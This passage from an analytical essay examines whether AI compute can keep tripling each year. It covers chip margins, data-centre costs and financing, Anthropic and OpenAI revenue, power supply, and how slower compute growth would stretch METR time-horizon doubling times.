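With *s* = 0.6, a dollar buys 2.5 times as much, which equals ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.4 = 2.7 years of growth at 1.4 times a year. Nesov used a slightly larger saving and got 2.8 years, out of the 22.5 years that a 2,000-fold increase would take with flat spending.

| Cost that disappears | Computing per dollar | Years saved if hardware improves 1.4 times a year | Years saved at 1.2 times a year | Share of the wait for 2,000-fold |
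|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 times | 0.9 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.1 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.7 | 5.0 | 12% |

Slower hardware progress makes the saving worth more years, but it lengthens the whole wait in the same proportion.

Nesov later estimated that Nvidia's margin makes up only about 25% of the cost of a data centre. According to SemiAnalysis figures he cited, a one-gigawatt site costs about $50 billion, including $22 billion for Nvidia's products. At Nvidia's overall gross margin of 73%, its gross profit on those products would be about $16 billion, or 32% of the site's cost. Both percentages are closer to the reader's 30% than to Nesov's earlier 60%, and Nvidia could not give up all of its gross margin because it needs some of it to pay for research.

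Another reader expected a larger gain, with Nvidia's falling margin making chips four times cheaper by 2045. That would add about 7% a year to price-performance over 20 years. But Nvidia's chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. If the total cost fell by 25%, the gain would be only 1.4% a year over the same period.

Nesov is right about the long run, but the reader's point matters more in the early 2030s than a saving of 2.7 years suggests. If hardware price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, a flat budget buys 5.4 times as much compute after five years. If costs also fell by 60% during those years, the same budget would buy 13 times as much, so compute would grow 1.7 times a year. With a 25% saving, it would grow just under 1.5 times a year. If margins fall before 2030 instead, the gain comes while compute is still growing quickly, and the slowdown afterwards is sharper.

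### Prices after 2030

Competition could make a chip like the B200 far cheaper than it was in 2025, while continued scarcity could make it more expensive. The table shows some possible prices for the same chip in 2025 dollars. The 50% margin is an assumption, chosen because it could still let a chip designer pay for a lot of research.

| Situation | Production cost | Gross margin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
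| 2025 | $6,400 | 82% | $35,000 |
| Competition, memory back at its 2025 price | $6,400 | 50% | $12,800 |
| Competition among chip designers, memory still scarce | $10,800 | 50% | $21,600 |
| Scarcity, Nvidia passes on only the extra cost | $10,800 | 73% | $39,400 |
| Scarcity, Nvidia keeps its percentage margin | $10,800 | 82% | $59,000 |

Nesov put the total cost of a Blackwell chip, including its share of servers and networking, at $55,000, of which about $20,000 is for everything except the chip. With full competition the total would fall to about $33,000. That 40% saving equals a year and a half of hardware progress at 1.4 times a year. In the most expensive case the total would rise to about $79,000, which would cancel about a year of progress.

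More expensive memory need not raise the price of a chip by that much. When chips are scarce, their price depends mainly on what buyers will pay. Nvidia may already charge close to that limit, in which case higher memory prices would shift profit from Nvidia to the memory makers and change little for buyers. Something like this has begun. Apart from state-owned firms, no other Asian company is now worth as much as TSMC, Samsung or SK hynix. So a fall in Nvidia's margin will not by itself show that computing is getting cheaper.

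Buyers will pay lower margins only when supply catches up with demand along the whole chain. Packaging may catch up soon, since Goldman Sachs expects TSMC's capacity to more than double in 2027 and grow another 27% in 2028. In chip manufacturing, *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Japanese newcomer Rapidus aims to undercut TSMC at 2 nm, but for now both TSMC and Samsung have more power over prices than before. Memory looks likely to stay scarce the longest. High prices are therefore more likely in 2030 than in 2035.

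If the entire fall from $35,000 to $12,800 happened during the 2030s, a dollar spent on servers and networking would buy about 5% more computing each year, on top of technical progress. With technical progress of 1.2 to 1.3 times a year, the total improvement would be 1.26 to 1.37 times a year, close to the old trend. Once margins could fall no further, the extra 5% would end and prices would follow manufacturing costs, which no longer fall much per transistor.

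## What it costs to keep building data centres, and who can pay

An AI chip needs a server, a network, a cooled building and electricity to work. Companies measure data centres by the electrical power they can use, and a one-gigawatt site draws as much as about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion for each gigawatt that reaches the servers. About $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land.

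### Why estimates per gigawatt differ

The figures in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study by Lee and Greenbaum (2026), give almost the same total for Nvidia's Rubin chips. They assume that each chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and uses 3,000 watts. A gigawatt therefore runs about 333,000 chips, which cost $27 billion. Buildings at $15 million per megawatt add $15 billion. Cooling and other overheads raise the site's demand to 1.2 gigawatts, so power plants at $2,500 per kilowatt add another $3 billion.

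Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a slightly higher figure, with 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The Information reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the cost at up to $50 billion. Networking is a fairly small part of these totals. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of capital expenditure into 60% for computing hardware, 30% for physical infrastructure and 10% for networking. At that share, networking would be about $4 billion of a $44 billion site.

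Sites with other companies' chips show why the estimates vary. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that investors had lent $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic, and $15.2 billion to put up buildings for 1.43 gigawatts. Anthropic's other large site, Amazon's Trainium data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate.

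| Site | Computing hardware | Buildings and other costs | Power plants | Total per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US site, Epoch AI | $30 billion | $14 billion | Not included | $44 billion |
| Nvidia Rubin, from Lee and Greenbaum's prices | $27 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $45 billion |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, Digital Citizen | $32 billion | $15 billion | Not separate | Up to $47 billion |
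| TPUs for Anthropic, debt raised | Up to $34.5 billion | $10.6 billion | Not separate | Up to $45 billion |
| Trainium at New Carlisle, Epoch AI | – | – | – | $32 billion |

New Carlisle looks cheap mainly because its gigawatts include power for cooling and other overheads. A whole site draws about 1.3 times as much power as its servers, so Epoch AI's typical cost is also close to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power.

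Suppliers' profit margins also affect the cost of data centres. The analyst Rasgon calculates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that if chip suppliers took a margin of about 50%, the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks. But customers who rent chips may not see that saving, since Anthropic's TPU sites cost about as much per gigawatt as Nvidia sites.

The amount of computing a gigawatt can power also depends on the chip. New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which works out at $50,000 each if the site cost the estimated $35 billion. By Nesov's figures, the Nvidia site in Abilene cost $40 billion to $45 billion for 1.0 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or about $38,000 each. New Carlisle's higher figure is hard to reconcile with the low price of Trainium chips. At what Amazon pays for its chips, 700,000 H100-equivalents would cost only about $4 billion,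 so the $35 billion estimate may well be too high.

### What a gigawatt costs each year

To compare hardware with electricity, the purchase price has to be turned into a yearly cost. If an owner pays for hardware in equal instalments over *n* years, at a yearly cost of capital *r* (the return that lenders and shareholders expect), then

*yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Financed over five years at 6%, $30 billion of hardware costs $7.1 billion a year. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt Nvidia site uses nearly the same rate for hardware, and sets the annual cost of buildings at 13% of their purchase price. For $14 billion of buildings, that is $1.8 billion a year.

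Epoch AI also assumes that servers run at 71% of their maximum power on average, that overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly electricity bill is 1 million kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834, or about $0.6 billion, which brings the total to $9.5 billion. Epoch AI's own total, which uses somewhat different prices and includes staff and taxes, is $8.5 billion.

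| Life of the chips | Hardware per year at 6% | Hardware per year at 10% | Whole site at 6% | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.2 billion | $12.1 billion | $13.6 billion | 4% |
| 5 years | $7.1 billion | $7.9 billion | $9.5 billion | 6% |
| 7 years | $5.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $7.8 billion | 8% |
| 10 years | $4.1 billion | $4.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 9% |

Doubling the price of electricity would add $0.6 billion a year, about as much as replacing the chips five months early or borrowing at 8.5% instead of 5.75%. Even Rasgon's electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year, for a site that runs at full power and pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, is less than a fifth of the yearly cost of the hardware. High electricity prices are therefore unlikely to stop anyone from building data centres, although a shortage of electricity can.

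### Why chips last longer when progress slows

Owners usually replace chips because newer ones are better, not because the old ones have broken. If hardware improves more slowly, they can keep chips longer, which lowers the yearly cost.

Suppose new chips are plentiful, so the income from a site with old chips falls by a factor of 1.4 a year. The owner should keep the old chips until this income no longer covers the building and electricity, which cost $2.4 billion a year. Until then, the income above that amount has to repay the $30 billion spent on hardware, with 6% interest.

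| Hardware improvement per year | How long the chips are worth running | First-year income the site needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 6 years | $18 billion |
| 1.3 times | 7 years | $16 billion |
| 1.2 times | 9 years | $13 billion |

If growth in hardware price-performance slows from 1.4 to 1.2 times a year, a new site needs about 30% less income. That saving equals two years of progress at the slower rate, but it comes only once and depends on chips surviving nine years of heavy use.

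Current replacement cycles are shorter. McKinsey's spending forecast assumes replacement every four years, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), while Google says its servers generally have useful lives of six years. Lee and Greenbaum find that rents for old A100 and H100 chips are high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more, but note that the present shortage could explain the high rents.

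A company that stops expanding gets another one-time saving by reusing its buildings, which lowers its cost from $44 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. A flat budget then buys up to 47% more hardware, equal to a little over a year of progress at 1.4 times a year. The saving may be smaller in practice. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centres designed less than two years ago can't supply enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

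### What the industry spends, and what tripling would cost

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter. But other companies also buy AI chips, and Epoch AI estimated in May that worldwide AI capital expenditure would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

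None of the four has given a figure for 2027. Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four together, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the large cloud companies. An increase from $730 billion to $1 trillion would be 37%, well below the recent 70% a year. But early forecasts have been too low before. In January 2026 the four companies' plans for the year totalled about $640 billion.

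If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, tripling the compute bought each year requires spending to grow by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.14 a year. The table starts from $1 trillion of spending in 2026 and assumes world output of $120 trillion, growing 3% a year after inflation.

| Year | AI capital expenditure | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $2.1 trillion | 1.7% |
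| 2028 | $4.6 trillion | 3.6% |
| 2029 | $9.8 trillion | 7.5% |
| 2030 | $21 trillion | 16% |
| 2031 | $45 trillion | 32% |
| 2032 | $97 trillion | 68% |

If hardware price-performance improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the cost in 2032 would exceed world output. Even at 1.4, tripling looks impossible by about 2030 unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. Optimistic spending forecasts already fall short of this path. According to Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, Dylan Patel expects spending of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028, including power plants and buildings that companies put up in advance.

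Compute could still grow faster than the hardware trend if spending grew more slowly. If AI's share of world output rose to 3% by 2032, spending would reach $4.3 trillion and purchases of compute would grow 1.8 times a year. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, derived from Wall Street's forecasts for Nvidia, has AI capital expenditure rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. That is 16% a year, enough for purchases of compute to grow 1.6 times a year. On this forecast, compute growth falls most of the way to the hardware trend even without a crash in spending.

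### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can pay

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

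Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion for Amazon. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that some of the commitments run until 2045.

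Anthropic can afford the next year of data-centre spending. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, roughly what the company earns in a year at its third-quarter pace. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November.

Anthropic's ability to pay for computing capacity in later years depends on revenue growth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Revenue would have to rise by half from its third-quarter pace to cover those five deals alone. Anthropic could save money by training less, since serving customers took less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026.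 But it may still have to pay for the chips, because about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion in late November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about as much as its annualised revenue. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

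### Whether revenue will keep up with compute

The best argument for continued growth is that revenue has so far risen faster than the cost of compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from $0.40 in early 2025. This growth did not simply come from taking OpenAI's customers, because the two companies' combined revenue also grew. According to You and Bye, their combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

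Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* imply that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose about 77% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose 47%. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.73.

One quarter isn't enough to show that the trend has turned. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, because demand exceeded the capacity it had booked. Cheaper capacity should replace some of this. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would still be 4.7 times as high after a year. But price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and competition could lead to more.

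You and Bye think the surge of 2026 may have come from coding agents reaching a critical level of ability, much as ChatGPT's launch brought a surge that later faded. If so, growth would depend on whether further improvements make AI useful for other kinds of work.

An estimate cited by You and Bye has the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year, about a fifth of what companies spend on AI infrastructure. Even if that revenue tripled every year, it would take until 2031 to overtake the spending needed to triple compute. Each would then equal about a third of world output.

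### The cloud companies and their lenders

AI developers own few of their data centres, so other companies have to raise most of the money. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

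Until recently the cloud companies could pay for construction out of their profits, but most no longer can. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion of free cash flow (the money left from operations after capital expenditure) in the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion for Google, Meta and Amazon that quarter.

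These companies can borrow a great deal. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Moody's considers the finances of the four largest very strong, but S&P Global has downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Shareholders have become less patient. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost more than 10% of its market value in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

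The companies' need for outside money could grow quickly. Bank of America forecasts capital expenditure of $1.16 trillion in 2027 and a cash shortfall of $163 billion, which implies that operations would bring in about $1 trillion. If spending then rose by 70% in 2028 and cash from operations rose by 20%, the shortfall would reach almost $800 billion. Investors might lend that much for a year or two if revenue were growing quickly, but they seem unlikely to do so for long.

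Epoch AI's August study gives the most detailed evidence that lenders would lend to a young AI company. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion building programme in November 2025, yet lenders provided nearly the whole amount. For the TPUs, a separate company borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the sale of the systems, and Broadcom covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

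Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that support, at 8.5%. The unsupported debt is also repaid after the rest, which raises its rate, so Broadcom's support accounts for at most the 2.75 percentage point difference. Google backs the rent on the buildings in a similar way.

The study supports its conclusion that finance is not the immediate limit, but it doesn't show that this financing method can grow indefinitely. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal, for a little over one gigawatt, is $29 billion. Twenty deals on the same terms would expose it to up to $580 billion, although the exposure on each shrinks as the customer pays. Lenders would eventually have to trust the AI developers themselves to repay, and would charge higher interest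 rates.

### Whether longer lead times slow growth

Developers also need time to turn money into computing power. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the delay between planning a project and using the results. Small developers can rent existing chips immediately, while the largest projects need new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.

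| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

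Edelman and Ho also argue that, because nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times slow each round. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would own or rent a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho's adjustment moves the date to about 2035.

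The size of the delay is uncertain, and Edelman and Ho accept that lead times might lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032, so the forecast of 2035 depends on delays accumulating from one round to the next.

The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. OpenAI's planned spending on compute tripled in 2026, faster than the assumed growth of 2.2 times. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is equivalent to growing 2.3 times a year. The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

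Companies have avoided much of the wait by ordering before they know the returns. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Google's parent had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Ordering early weakens the second step of Edelman and Ho's argument, but it replaces a delay with a financial risk. If AI revenue disappoints in 2028, companies will keep opening data centres for a year or two because they can't cancel the orders. Investors would then have good reason to wait for returns before funding more.

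Some delays are already visible. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Meta's leases on two large sites in Texas and Louisiana begin only in 2028 and 2029. A tenfold increase from today's largest projects would also need new chip factories, which take longer to build than anything the industry has needed so far.

### Power from the grid, on site and in orbit

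Getting electricity to a new data centre takes longer than the cost of electricity would suggest, because developers must wait for permits, grid connections, transformers and turbines. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. That could shorten the wait, but new power lines and plants would still take years. Edelman and Ho note that the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

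A company can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. At Lee and Greenbaum's price, enough generating capacity for a gigawatt of servers costs about $3 billion, or 7% of the total. If the rush doubled that price, the extra $3 billion would pay for itself if it got finished servers running five months sooner, because $30 billion of hardware costs $7.1 billion a year whether it runs or not. Developers can therefore outbid most other buyers of turbines. Siemens Energy and GE Vernova are expanding, but developers can't make factories produce more turbines immediately.

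Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centres need and to bring new power generation online. Some of its power contracts last 20 years, while its TPU leases last five. If demand for AI fell, the company could stop replacing chips much sooner than it could stop paying for power.

Orbital data centres would avoid the grid by running on solar panels. They would save at most the cost of buildings and electricity, which is $2.4 billion of the $9.5 billion annual cost of a site on the ground. The owner would have to pay for satellites, panels, radiators and launches out of that saving. Repairs would also be difficult. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, the hardware would cost $4.1 billion more each year, which is more than the entire saving.

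No company operates an orbital data centre with anywhere near a gigawatt of capacity, so the technology can't relieve the shortage of grid connections this decade. SpaceX is best placed to launch one, but it plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee.

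## How much AI capabilities slow when compute growth slows

Companies probably can't keep tripling the AI compute they buy each year beyond about 2030. The most direct estimate of how a compute slowdown would affect AI capabilities comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. The paper concludes that the horizon's growth slows in proportion to compute growth, so if the growth rate of compute halves on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

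### How the model links compute to capability

In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y = F(A × C)*

Doubling efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling compute. Efficiency improves when developers run experiments, so its rate of change depends on *E*, the compute they spend on experiments:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

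Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E^λ ÷ A^β*. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

*growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E*

Developers who stopped adding compute for experiments would still find better methods, but more and more slowly.

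Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model this can happen only if *F* is a power law, with *Y* proportional to *(A × C)^γ*. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, then

*growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. If compute triples each year, methods improve 2.8-fold a year (3^0.95) and the horizon grows 2.6-fold a year, doubling every eight and a half months. METR originally measured a slightly shorter doubling time of seven months.

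### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family share the same methods but differ in compute. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

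If the power law holds, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give parallel straight lines. The fitted lines shared one slope, but each combination of model family and benchmark could have its own starting level. After accounting for those levels, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation across 30 data points.

The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter models on the same text, which left the largest with relatively little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same predicted training error. This raised the R-squared to 0.949. After this adjustment, the slope implies that ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

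Two model families are a narrow basis for a forecast into the 2030s, and the adjustment didn't remove all of the levelling off. A curve that flattens fits slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. Under that curve, a slowdown in compute growth delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the proportional rule understates the delay.

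### The forecast for month-long tasks

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute using OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, and assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute stays near its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

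The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves at the end of 2028, a milestone due by then isn't delayed. One that was due a year later arrives two years after the slowdown instead of one, and one that was due five years later arrives after ten.

### The same calculation with newer figures

If compute growth slows from 3 times a year to 1.7 times, as Dwarkesh Patel's figures imply, the logarithm of compute grows 52% more slowly. A seven-month doubling time then becomes about 14.5 months.

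But time horizons are now growing faster than in the original data. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 197 days over the whole period. By October, its estimate for the period since 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The table applies the proportional rule to both starting points.

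| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time, if it was 7 months at 3 times | Doubling time, if it was 129 days at 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.7 times | 14.5 months | 8.8 months |
| 1.4 times | 23 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 times | 42 months | 26 months |

Starting from today's pace, a fall in compute growth to 1.7-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time to about nine months, not much slower than the old trend. The slowdown is larger if compute was growing faster before the fall. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and a fall from that rate to 1.7-fold would lengthen the doubling time from 129 days to 11 months.

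The forecast dates are even more outdated than the growth rates. According to Metavert, the leading models that METR has measured probably have horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. METR last added a model in May 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days from then, it will reach a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027 at 50% reliability and in spring 2028 at 80%, so a slowdown that starts after 2028 would not delay either milestone.

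OpenAI's spending projection is also old. The company's annualised revenue has nearly quadrupled since it made the projection.

The faster doubling is also a problem for the model, which derives its power law from constant growth in both compute and the horizon. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but compute growth did not speed up to match.

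Compute growth could still explain the recent speed-up, because developers began with very little reinforcement learning and could increase the compute for it much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. If that is right, the seven-month doubling time is the better starting point for the 2030s. The slowdown hasn't yet appeared at Anthropic, where METR found faster progress up to October 2026.

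### What a time horizon leaves out

An AI with a month-long time horizon can't necessarily do a month of a professional's normal work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times also have little background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours.

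Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, while real work is messy. This is a reason to doubt that AI with a month-long horizon on METR's tasks could complete month-long projects at work, though five months of data from one company is too little to establish a rival trend.

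### Whether research labour can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main equation. They assume that experiment compute is what limits how fast methods improve, which rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress on existing chips.

An appendix adds human researchers to the analysis, with labour making up 67% of the research input and OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still contributes both through experiments and through training the model itself.

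By the same equation, if compute growth fell from 3x to 1.7x a year, research labour, human and AI combined, would have to grow 5.2x a year to keep the horizon on its old path. Hiring people could never achieve that. Adding AI systems that do research might for a while, but they need chips to run on, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, so slower compute growth could limit their number as well as their experiments.

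This equation also assumes that labour and compute can replace each other fairly well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute indefinitely, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the result. The table shows what happens if research labour grows tenfold while compute stays the same, assuming both mattered equally at the start.

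| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 times | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Wages rose over this period while computing got much cheaper. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee:

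*ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant*

This baseline model gives σ = 2.58, which means that compute and labour can easily replace each other. But researchers needed bigger experiments in 2024 than in 2016, because the models had grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version that counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can run. In this version σ is −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

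The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If research depends on the number of computing operations, they seem to have been switching to a cheaper input, but if it depends on large experiments, they seem to have been paying more for something they couldn't replace.

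Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption could badly distort the frontier-experiments result if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was constant at some other value. The baseline estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently, which changes the result from easy substitution to mild dependence on compute.

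METR compared the two inputs more directly by giving six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete in public (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). The budget covered running the AI and the compute for its experiments. The volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction had cost about $2,500 of human work.

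GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but they produced more improvement per dollar than people only at budgets up to about $3,300. Some older models achieved no gains. Newer models may do better, but in mid-2026 spending more on AI models was not yet a good way to replace human researchers in this kind of work.

### Better methods that pay off only at large scale

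Slower compute growth could reduce gains from better methods even if research continued as before. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where these gains came from. They trained small models, removed improvements such as newer optimisers one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the models then needed to reach the same accuracy.

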